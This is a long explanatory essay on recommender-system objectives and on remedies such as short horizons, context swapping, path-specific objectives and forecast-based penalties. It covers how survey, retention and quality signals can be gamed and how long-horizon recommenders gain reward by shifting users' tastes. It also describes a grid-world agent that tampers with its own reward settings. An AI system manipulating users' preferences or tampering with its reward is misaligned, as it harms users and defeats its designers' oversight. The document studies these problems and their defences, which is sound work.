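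The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube once offered a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Asking "Does this post make you angry?" also produced quite different answers from asking whether it would make other people angry. A company can therefore try out wordings until one supports a change it already wants to make. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Its aim was probably good, but a company could do the same for a worse purpose.

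Survey questions about the whole service avoid some of these problems, but the answers barely change. When Facebook overhauled its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Few companies have enough users to detect changes that small, let alone use them to tune a ranking.

Another approach is to ask people how much they expect to like something before they watch it. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. However, most members ignored the prompts, and those who were surest of their predictions were somewhat too optimistic. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a similar difficulty at POPROX, an academic news service.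 Its researchers use surveys to learn whether "passive" readers are satisfied, but answering is voluntary and unpaid, and the team was looking into whether it needed to offer incentives.

### Whether people come back

A service can measure retention, meaning whether people keep returning, for every user without a survey. In the two-selves model, retention is also better evidence of what users value than session length is, because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app.

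The effects of ranking content by quality can take a long time to measure. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happened when YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse experiment, removing some quality rules from a random group's feeds. These people were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Companies typically run launch experiments for only one or two weeks, which would have given the wrong answer about the long-term effect in both cases.

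Even a long test reveals little about how much people value a service. In the model, users return whenever their expected welfare is above zero, so a service that leaves them with 1 unit of welfare retains them as well as one that leaves them with 10. Real users may also return out of habit, as the smartphone experiment described earlier suggests, even when they would rather not.

Meta has also tried to measure retention with a survey question. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared the answers with those to two older questions, about whether a video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched their interests. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 responses from 18 countries.

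| Information used to predict next-day return | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% |

Neither of the older questions significantly improved the predictions. Knowing people's opinions of a video barely helped Meta predict whether they would return the next day. This doesn't contradict the Facebook Reels result, because ranking a whole feed by predicted interest could still bring people back over several weeks.

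When Meta added the "likely to return" prediction to its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" taps fell by 2.6%, so people seem to have disliked less of what they saw. But users answer the new question by predicting their own behaviour, so a man who watches until 2 a.m. every night and hates it should answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

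### Controls and the effort of using them

Users can also tell a service what they want through controls such as "not interested", muting a word or choosing a chronological feed. These are cheap for the company, but most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of their users touched any control apart from following accounts. The default setting can make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

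Feedback controls are useful even when people rarely use them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Predicting negative reactions and using the predictions in the ranking still raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Controls fail when people misuse them, for instance by reporting posts they merely disagree with, so some platforms limit how much one person's reports count.

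*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a version of the two-selves model to study how hard it is for someone to steer a recommender that maximises engagement. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once one of those songs starts, she listens for longer, so the service has a reason to keep choosing them. She can discourage it only by refusing to play them, which means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

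Let r(b) be the reward she gets from calm music and r(a) the smaller reward she gets from the singer. Suppose also that the service's other users mostly push it towards the singer. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the number of recommendations she plans ahead is greater than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 1 to her and the singer 0.8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead for refusing the singer to be worthwhile. If the singer is worth 0.95, she has to look more than 20 ahead, because she loses 0.95 with each refusal and gains only 0.05 from each later improvement. If she doesn't look that far ahead, her best choice is to accept the singer, and the service keeps playing the singer.

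A small button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. With the button, the threshold is

(r(b) − k·r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

where c is the cost of pressing it and k is how long calm music holds her attention as a fraction of how long the singer does. If k is 0.5 and c is 0.05, the thresholds fall from 5 to 3.25 and from 20 to 11.5. She no longer has to refuse every song to make her point.

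This is a reason to make the "not interested" button easy to see and give it real weight. But Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them, that the service knows how they behave, and that users' interests stay fixed during a session. If the service is gradually changing a listener's taste, the listener might never think to press the button.

### Feeds that people design themselves

People can describe the whole feed they want instead of reacting to one item at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. The participants spent a minute scrolling through eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They engaged with low-quality sources about as much as with high-quality ones but gave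 significantly more coins to the high-quality ones.

In interviews, the participants made news feeds by choosing and ordering posts from a set of 15. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they received on Facebook. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement-ranked feed less than random feeds did. Random feeds put some popular posts near the top by chance, so the participants must have moved popular posts down or left them out.

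The study's design made this striking result likely. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between what they clicked on and what they said they wanted. Participants also made feeds for an invented person, such as a young activist, which probably encouraged them to choose what people ought to read. And no real platform ranks posts by total engagement alone, regardless of who is looking. Even so, four of the 20 participants produced something much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a company, and the other two couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

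In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people design their own feeds. Each person first wrote a description of a feed they would like. A chatbot then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the tone of the posts, while the other half wrote a second description with the help of instructions. A language model used each description to pick posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets people build their own feeds, and participants compared their two feeds without being told which was which.

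| Second feed based on | Preferred it | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped because people tend to leave things out when they describe what they want. One participant asked for sports news and got a feed full of football from leagues they didn't follow. But 29% of those interviewed still preferred the feed from their first attempt, often because the new one was repetitive. The study also doesn't show that people prefer such feeds to an engagement-ranked one, since both feeds it compared came from users' own descriptions. The session took about 40 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on their settings.

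### Scores that don't depend on the viewer

A quality rating scores the item itself and is the same for everyone who sees it. Google pays people to rate search results, and other companies train software on human ratings or use simple rules. One of Facebook's rules compared the traffic a website got from Facebook with the traffic it got elsewhere. Trained software can score every post, so the ratings aren't sparse. The main drawbacks are the raters' wages and the engagement the company loses in the short run.

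These ratings seem to work. In the 2020 election experiments, switching to a chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the switch also removed the quality scores used in the ranked feeds. The experiments therefore compared chronological feeds with feeds ranked by both engagement and quality, not by engagement alone.

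The drawback is that someone has to decide what quality means, and their decision applies to everybody. A diet video may be harmless to most viewers and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, yet it gets the same quality score for both. YouTube has tried to deal with this by reducing the amount of "unhealthy" content that the most exposed 5% of viewers see.

A company can leave more of the judgement to users by favouring posts that appeal to people in opposed groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 left-wing viewers and 50 of 1,000 right-wing viewers like one post, while 400 of each group like another. The first wins on total likes, 950 to 800. If the company scores each post by its approval rate in the less enthusiastic group, the second wins, 40% to 5%. Twitter's Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts, favours notes that get support from both sides of a dispute.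 In 2020 Facebook found that comments with politically mixed support tended to be much higher quality than those supported by one side.

To do this, a company has to work out which group each user belongs to, and many people would object to that. It also needs reactions from both groups to the same post, but a personalised feed may rarely show a post to both. The method is meant to reduce division, not manipulation in general, so a cliffhanger that keeps both Republicans and Democrats up late would score very well. The evidence that it reduces polarisation is also thin, since a ranker of this type had no detectable effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

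### Satisfied users whose wants have changed

Suppose a company replaces clicks with honest, accurate reports of satisfaction. In the earlier example, one showing of Topic B gave the user a taste for it. If "clicks on" is changed to "is satisfied with" in that example, showing B still gets the higher total over ten steps, so a long-horizon recommender still scores higher by changing the user. The same would be true of a chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up ratings.

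The table applies this reasoning to each target. The entries are judgements from how the signals work, not experimental results.

| Target | A reply the user regrets | A false belief that brings the user back | A new taste that makes the user easier to please |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks or viewing time | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Satisfaction survey | Penalised, if the regret comes before the question | Rewarded | Rewarded |
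| Retention | Rewarded, if it becomes a habit | Rewarded | Rewarded, if the user returns more |
| "Not interested" and similar controls | Penalised, if the user bothers | Rarely penalised | Rarely penalised |
| Quality rating | Penalised, if raters dislike the post | Penalised, if raters spot the falsehood | Not rewarded |
| Approval across groups | Usually penalised, if the quarrel is political | Rewarded, if both sides believe it | Barely rewarded |

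A satisfaction survey therefore helps mainly with the first column. It also makes some preference shifts less effective at raising the system's score. Turning someone into a person who argues all evening may double their replies, but it won't raise their ratings unless they enjoy arguing. Shifts that make people easier to satisfy can still raise the score, including those that lower their standards.

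A little evidence suggests that people's standards can change. In the Bluesky study, people who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed from their original description. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great among those who hadn't been interviewed. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. If one conversation can raise people's standards, months of undemanding videos might lower them, though nobody has tested this. People would then give higher ratings in the company's survey, which would look like success.

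A real system that gets fewer than one survey answer per 10,000 views could hardly learn that a video in March makes someone easier to please in May. A short-horizon ranker is also not rewarded for later changes in its users, whatever it predicts. But A/B tests can still select for rankers that cause these changes, and Meta judged its interest survey a success partly because retention improved in every use of it that the company describes.

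Quality ratings do best in the last column because they don't depend on the viewer, so changing the viewer can't raise them. In practice, companies add these ratings to a formula that still includes predicted engagement, which still rewards changing people. Ranking by quality alone would remove that reward, but everyone would get the same feed.

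## Removing the reward for changing the user

A designer who wants to keep a personalised feed can keep the same target but change which gains the system gets credit for. The system's score still counts clicks or good survey answers, but excludes anything gained by altering the user's tastes. The designer has to specify which tastes the system shouldn't be rewarded for changing, but not which tastes people ought to have.

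The easiest way to remove the reward for changing the user is to shorten the system's time horizon. In the example with two topics, a system that counts only the next click shows Topic A, which the user clicks on half the time, rather than the unfamiliar Topic B.

### Drift under a short horizon

That result depends on the starting numbers. Suppose the user clicks on B with probability 0.55 from the start. The short-horizon system now shows B, and the user's interest rises to 0.8, as it would if the system were still rewarded for changing the user.

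*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item eventually drifts arbitrarily far from where it began if the system never stops showing the item. Even interests that only fluctuate at random can meet these conditions, so we can learn little about real people from the theorem. The paper's simulation is more useful because it compares how fast different recommenders cause drift.

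The simulation had one user and 100 items, and the recommender showed five items at each of 5,000 steps. For about half the items, each click made the user slightly more interested and each refusal slightly less. For the rest, clicks slightly reduced interest and refusals slightly increased it. The user's interests drifted fastest by far under a recommender that always showed the items whose appeal would grow most, which also maximised clicks in the long run. The second-fastest drift came from a perfect short-horizon recommender, which knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five current favourites. Two standard algorithms that had to discover the user's interests by trial caused slower drift. Random recommendations also caused some drift, but it was the slowest.

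So a short horizon slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Making the ranker's predictions more accurate can speed the drift up again, and so weaken the safeguard.

Jiang and colleagues suggest continual random exploration and a growing supply of new items, so that the system doesn't show any single item for ever. When the supply grew steadily, drift stopped for all but the two recommenders with perfect knowledge. But adding a little random exploration to the perfect short-horizon recommender made drift faster, because it found items that clicks reinforced more strongly than the user's original favourites. A growing supply also helps only if people become attached to single items rather than to subjects. A video site gets new videos every minute, but a user can still watch a thousand different videos about one conspiracy theory.

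Users can limit the drift themselves, at least in theory. In the model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the opinion of someone who always clicks settles at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where x₀ is the person's original opinion, u₀ is the position the system recommends, and η, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly the person holds on to the original opinion. If η is 0.7, a person who starts at 0 and sees only content at 1 ends up at 0.3. People who click less as their opinion moves can keep the change within a limit they choose. They would have to notice the change first, which is hard if it takes months.

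### What companies gain from a longer horizon

With a short horizon, the owner loses some engagement, and recent commercial tests give an idea of how much. Pinterest engineers compared two rankers on 40 million users of a video feed (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *RecoMind*). One ranker chose the videos that users were most likely to save. The other used reinforcement learning to maximise the same "save" score over a whole session. Under the second ranker, users saved 3.69% more videos and watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds.

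The first figure is the fairer comparison, since both rankers optimised for saves and neither for watching. As with YouTube's gains in watch time, neither figure measures whether the system changed anyone's tastes. The discount factor was 0.75, so a save ten videos later counted about 6% as much as an immediate one. With that discount and the click rates of the two-topic example, showing B gives a higher discounted total of clicks if the new taste takes three showings to form, but not if it takes four.

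Companies can also lengthen the horizon without reinforcement learning, so an audit that looked only for reinforcement learning would miss this method. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest did this on its home feed, search, related items and notifications. For each item in the training data, engineers add up the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed later in the session, giving less weight to those further from the item. The ranker learns to predict this total, and the prediction is added to the weighted sum that orders the feed.

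On Pinterest's home feed, one version of this reward raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and total time in the app by 0.10%. Pinterest also doubled the training weight of examples in which someone engaged with an item unlike any of their established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest then rose by 0.18%. Many users probably welcome this, but it means a live system is now rewarded for widening what people want.

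*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports similarly small gains at Kuaishou, where reinforcement learning on the long-term value of viewers' relationships with video-makers raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper calls even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant and equates it with millions of extra active users. That estimate seems too high, since 0.021% of a billion people is 210,000. Still, a company that considers a gain of this size significant is unlikely to give it up because a designer thinks it is small.

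### Rotating the users

Even a company that keeps its rankers short-sighted can bring the long horizon back through an outer loop, such as A/B tests that select for return visits. Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy for this, which they call context swapping. It works as follows:

1. The designer sets up as many copies of the environment as there are learners. On a real platform, each copy would be a separate group of users.
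2. Each learner makes a recommendation to its current group and collects the reward.
3. Every learner then moves to the next group, so a different learner inherits the users it has just influenced.
4. The outer loop compares the learners, and copies the best ones, before any of them has returned to a group it has already served.

The prisoner's dilemma test described earlier shows why swapping should work. Cooperating lowers a learner's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward in the same environment by 1. Without swapping, a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the outer loop favours the cooperator. With swapping, a single cooperator in a rotation of defectors always arrives just after a defector and earns −1, while the learner that follows it earns 0.5 and the others earn −0.5. The cooperator earns the least, so the outer loop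 replaces it.

In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The largest exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Swapping also stopped cooperation in the Q-learning agents that had sometimes cooperated without an outer loop.

Swapping failed in the simulated news recommender. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with the outer loop, users' interests drifted about as fast and as far as before. They think swapping doesn't suit this setting because the groups of users start out alike but develop differently, so the best recommendations for one group stop being the best for another. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the test in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, swapping seemed to help at first, but only because it slowed learning.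 Later it made the learners more accurate, and users' tastes drifted further.

The method has other requirements that a real platform would struggle to meet. The groups mustn't influence one another, but people in different groups share posts and talk. Each learner eventually returns to its old group, so it still benefits from any influence that outlasts a full rotation. The learners must also be rivals, because if they are all copies of one version of the ranker, the benefits of their influence go back to that version.

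A company could apply the same idea to its A/B tests by moving each user between versions every day. The tests would then not credit any version with the return visits that its own habit-forming feed had produced. But they would also miss benefits that take longer to appear, such as the extra watch time that YouTube saw only months after it demoted tabloid-style videos.

### Scoring recommendations as if tastes had not changed

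Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective remedy. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to manipulate, and they give political beliefs as an example. A path-specific objective rewards a system for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. For a recommender whose delicate part is the user's tastes, the score of a recommendation a is

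U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is total engagement, ā is a default recommendation, and Z_ā stands for the tastes the user would have had after the default. An ordinary long-horizon system instead uses the tastes that a itself would produce.

To calculate the score, the designer chooses a default, predicts how the user's tastes would develop under it, and then predicts how a user with those tastes would respond to the recommendation under consideration. In the two-topic example, with "always show A" as the default, the expected clicks over ten steps are:

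| Plan | Scoring | B starts at 0.30 | B starts at 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | Ordinary or path-specific | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always B | Ordinary | 7.5 | 7.75 |
| Always B | Path-specific | 3.0 | 5.5 |

If B starts at 0.30, the path-specific objective makes A the better plan. If B starts at 0.55, B is the better plan even without a change in the user's taste, so the system shows B and the user's taste changes.

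A system that counts only the next click would make the same two choices. But a system with the path-specific objective can still look ahead in other respects. If the designer marks tastes as delicate but not trust in the service, the system still has an incentive to avoid clickbait, unlike a one-step system.

The scores depend on the default. If the designer above had chosen "always show B" as the default, the user in the comparison would also have had the taste for B, and B would have scored 7.5. A company that uses its existing engagement-ranked feed as the default therefore takes that feed's effects on people as given.

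The system may also take advantage of changes that it causes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective, scored as if the person were still on the path, takes the long path. But if it sometimes moves at random and knocks the person into the river by mistake, it then takes the short path. Adapting this way is sensible in the toy example, but a recommender would likewise exploit any taste that its own random trials had created, even one for conspiracy videos.

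### What the calculation requires

The designer needs a causal diagram that separates tastes from everything else, a way to observe tastes, and a prediction of how they would develop under the default. Even a randomised experiment can't measure everything the calculation needs. To check the figure of 3.0 in the table, researchers would have to show someone B ten times and record their clicks while their tastes developed as if they had seen A ten times instead. Farquhar and colleagues note that single-step effects are an exception. A company could keep people on the default feed for a month, switch some of them to a new ranker, and measure their first responses. But this would miss effects on trust and everything else that takes time to change, and capturing those effects was the reason for preferring a path-specific objective to a short horizon.

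In a simulation, the designer knows the causes and can do the full calculation. Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulated news readers as Krueger and colleagues and changed only the score by which the outer loop selected learners. Instead of asking how well a learner predicted the readers' actual clicks, the loop asked how well it would have done if their tastes had followed a default course. The researchers tried three defaults:

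- Tastes stayed as they were at the start.
- Tastes developed as they would have under random recommendations.
- Each type of reader gradually came to like its favourite kind of article a little more.

All three defaults slowed the drift in tastes compared with ordinary selection. They were about as accurate and took less than 15% more training time. The random-recommendation default did slightly better than the other two. Readers' loyalty to the service kept changing as before, which was intended, because the researchers had not marked loyalty as delicate.

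Tastes still drifted because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw. A path-specific objective makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. The shift in policy views in the X experiment gives some reason to doubt this.

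### Do users' opinions rule these remedies out?

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that designers can't simply borrow remedies from research on reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the rule that determines its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent in a small grid world that should collect diamonds, but whose initial settings reward it for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain tiles, so an ordinary agent turns on the rewards for both rocks and diamonds and collects both. One remedy is to score the agent by the settings it would have had under a safe default policy.

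Several of these remedies, including that one, assume that what the user really wants has no direct effect on what happens next. This is reasonable in the grid, where wanting diamonds doesn't move them. It is false of a feed, because users' opinions affect what they click on, and the system learns from those clicks. If the designer removed the link between opinions and clicks, the system couldn't learn what anyone likes. A recommender that changes its users also leaves the scoring rule intact, since a click is worth one point both before and after the change.

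The best reply is that the designer can use a path-specific objective, which removes the link from recommendations to opinions only when calculating the score and keeps the link from opinions to clicks. The system can still learn that Alice likes politics and recommend political articles to her, but it is not rewarded for making Bob interested in politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that one remedy of this kind could carry over in principle. The designer would build a model of each user's preferences and reward the system for the engagement that the model predicts, whatever the user does. They object that nobody knows how to make such a model detailed enough, or how to let it change when the user does. Someone who took up politics on their own would get poor service from a system that relied on an old model of their preferences.

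Freezing the model can also trap people. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, Bob would stop believing conspiracy theories if the system left him alone. But if the system learned his preferences while he was a believer, it satisfies them best by continuing to show him conspiracy theories, which keeps him a believer.

The designer can avoid an outdated model by measuring the user's tastes again before every recommendation and holding them fixed only when calculating future engagement. This would pick up the new interest in politics, but also any interest the feed had caused by accident, so many small, unrewarded changes could still add up to a large one. The reply therefore answers the claim that no remedy can work because of where opinions are in the diagram, but not the objection that the necessary model of the user doesn't exist.

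Kasirzadeh and Evans would instead combine several models, one for each group with an interest in the feed, such as users, video-makers and society at large. Only the model representing users would have to avoid reinforcement learning. But a model that plans ahead for video-makers could get more reward by turning casual viewers into devoted fans, so the incentive to change users might return through that model.

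No published study appears to have tested context swapping or a path-specific objective on a live recommender. Related work that allows for changing tastes has not been tested on live platforms either. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, some of them at Meta, balanced clicks against the consumption of harmful content, but they tested their method on film data with partly simulated users. The live tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou went in the opposite direction, adding credit for later engagement to systems that had mostly counted immediate responses.

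## Penalising predicted changes in what users want

A path-specific objective gives a recommender no credit for changing its users' tastes, but their tastes may change anyway, and the designer finds out only after launch. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues, among them Stuart Russell, proposed forecasting the change beforehand and subtracting it from the system's score. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn from past logs how preferences move in response to what users see.
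2. Simulate how the same users' preferences would move under a new recommender.
3. Compare the predicted shifts with shifts that the designer considers safe.
4. Train the new recommender with a penalty for the difference.

### Forecasting a shift before launch

A log records which items a user saw and which one they chose, but not what they wanted, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to guess a user's current preferences from that user's history. A fixed formula, called the choice model, turns the guess into a probability for each item in the next set. If the user picks an item to which the formula gave a low probability, training adjusts the network. With enough examples, the network learns how preferences tend to change without being given any rules about it.

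To test a new recommender, the designer has it choose a set of items for a simulated user. The network estimates the user's preferences, the choice model picks an item, and the program adds the result to the user's history as if it were real. The program repeats this process for each step of the forecast. Averaging many runs gives the predicted preferences.

Existing users are a problem because the current recommender has already influenced them. If it has pushed someone's preferences to an extreme, a forecast that starts from those preferences may show little further change under a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues train another network to infer users' original preferences from their later choices, so that the simulation can start from there.

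### The distance and the penalty

The method measures how far a predicted shift is from a safe one as follows:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences the user would have after a safe shift. Items and preferences are both lists of numbers, and multiplying them gives the engagement. D is the engagement the system gets minus the engagement the same items would get from a user with preferences uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ.

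In the two-topic example, we treat the user's starting preferences as safe. Showing B ten times gets 7.5 clicks, but it would get only 3.0 if the user's interest had not changed, so the distance is 4.5. Showing A ten times gets 5.0 clicks and changes nothing, so its distance is zero. If ν is the weight of the penalty, B scores 7.5 − 4.5ν and A scores 5.0. A scores higher when ν is above 2.5/4.5, or about 0.56.

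The penalty is easier to understand if we write E for the engagement the system gets and S for the engagement under safe preferences:

E − νD = E − ν(E − S) = (1 − ν)E + νS

So the penalised score is a weighted average of the two. At a weight of 1, only S is left, which in this example is the path-specific score from the previous section. At any lower weight, the system keeps part of what it gains by changing the user, and a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. If B were more captivating and the click rate rose to 0.95 instead of 0.8, the designer would need to raise the weight from 0.56 to about 0.66.

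A weight above 1 would discourage change, but it would also make the coefficient of E negative, so the system would score higher if users came to like the displayed items less.

D also misses some changes altogether because it covers only the items the user picks. Suppose showing B also destroys the user's interest in A. The distance is still 4.5 because the system has stopped showing A.

### What happened in the simulation

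Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items were points on a circle, and users got more from items closer to their preferences. These preferences started at around 130 degrees and moved according to a rule adapted from economics, in which people gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to be offered. Users' choices were least random when their preferences were near 270 degrees, with a second, weaker peak of consistency near 80 degrees. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users to 270 degrees, where they were more predictable, as in Russell's argument.

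The long-horizon recommender pushed most users into one region of the circle, and the short-horizon one did the same less strongly. Users drifted towards the other peak under random recommendations.

The researchers scored each recommender by adding up engagement under the user's actual preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. They trained the penalised recommenders on the same three measures, weighted equally.

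| Engagement under | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

By this measure, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. The second comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the penalised system was trained on the same sum that the researchers used to judge it. The individual rows are more informative. The ordinary long-horizon system scored 7.49 with its users, but the same items would have had a slightly negative value under the preferences those users started with.

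The penalised system gets 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon system and about 8% less than the short-horizon one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but companies that celebrate a 0.02% gain in retention would not consider either loss slight.

The penalised system also got more engagement under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their actual ones (5.28), so its distance from the initial preferences is negative. Users' preferences had shifted slightly, and the system was still choosing items that would have suited them better before the shift.

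These figures assume that the designer knows exactly how users' preferences change. The researchers repeated the test using the network's forecasts instead of the true rules. A penalised system trained only on simulated users still did well on the "real" ones, scoring 15.52 against 3.36 for an unpenalised system trained the same way. The forecast score for that unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice its true score. But the forecasts still ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, so they were useful for flagging bad systems. The error was largest for the worst system, perhaps because a recommender that drives people to extremes produces histories unlike any in the logs.

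Forecasts of this general kind can work on a real service. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a simulator trained only on data from a recommender's old policy. Its forecasts for a new policy, based on 200,000 simulated users, were closer to the results after launch than those of a live experiment on 134,000 people, though the live experiment's margins of error were wide. According to the paper, this should work only if the training data are varied and the new policy isn't radically different from earlier ones. The simulator also forecast what users would see and select, which a company can check afterwards more directly than it could check a forecast of their preferences.

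### Inferring preferences from choices

The choice model connects the clicks in the log to the preferences behind them, and the designer has to assume it. Carroll and colleagues use a standard formula from economics:

probability of choosing item x ∝ exp(β x·u)

The number β sets how consistently people choose what they prefer. At zero they choose at random, and at a high value they nearly always pick their favourite.

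Suppose a user who sees a calm post and an angry post side by side picks the angry one 73% of the time. Under this formula, β times the difference in value between the posts is then about 1. If the designer assumes that β is 1, they will infer that the user values the angry post 1 unit more. If β is really 4, the difference is only a quarter of a unit. Now suppose the share rises to 88% over a month, which doubles the product to about 2. The designer can't tell from the clicks whether the user's taste for angry posts has doubled or the user has become twice as consistent with the same taste.

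Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when β is wrong. With a moderate error, the estimates of preferences were nearly as good as the best possible ones, but they worsened as the error grew. The wrong formula also predicted users' choices less well, so a company could compare several formulas on its own logs and keep the one that predicts best. This check is limited because different preferences can produce exactly the same choices. The researchers acknowledge this limit and found that it caused no problems in their simulation.

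I would expect it to cause more trouble with real people, who click for reasons that the formula leaves out.

The formula treats every choice as a sign of what someone wants. If a user answers a jibe on impulse and regrets it, the network records a taste for jibes. If a video has convinced a viewer that a common food is poisonous, the network may record a new interest in food scares, even though the viewer's beliefs have changed, not their wishes. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its "preferences" describe behaviour in the moment, not what people want in the long term.

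### Which changes count as safe?

The penalty also depends on the baseline, the course of preferences that the designer treats as safe. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because people change their minds all the time without being manipulated. The second is how preferences would develop under random recommendations, which at least prevent the recommender from choosing what users see. This approximates how preferences would develop if users knew about all the available content and chose freely from it, which nobody can observe.

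A random feed also affects users, as the drift in the simulation showed. Its content depends on what people upload. If a fifth of a site's videos promote gambling, about a fifth of the "natural" feed will too. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking. They would judge a shift by whether the user wants it, which suggests using the preferences the user would endorse as a third baseline.

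The choice matters a great deal for someone recovering from an addiction. Suppose a user clicks on gambling videos 80% of the time and on football videos 40% of the time. If the service shows only football, interest in football rises to 70% after the first video. Over ten steps, gambling gets 8.0 clicks and football gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. Suppose also that under random recommendations the rates would average 60% for gambling and 50% for football, and that the user would like them to be 10% and 70%. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the scores are:

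| Baseline | Gambling | Football | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial preferences | 8.00 | 5.35 | Gambling |
| Random recommendations | 7.00 | 5.85 | Gambling |
| Preferences the user endorses | 4.50 | 6.85 | Football |

With the first baseline, the penalty makes matters worse. It takes no points from the gambling feed, because that feed leaves the user unchanged, but it takes 1.35 points from the feed that helps.

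Education causes a similar problem. A student who starts out bored by mathematics and comes to enjoy proofs has had a large preference shift, so a service that achieves this is penalised heavily under the first baseline. Random videos rarely teach anyone to enjoy proofs, so the second baseline hardly helps. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

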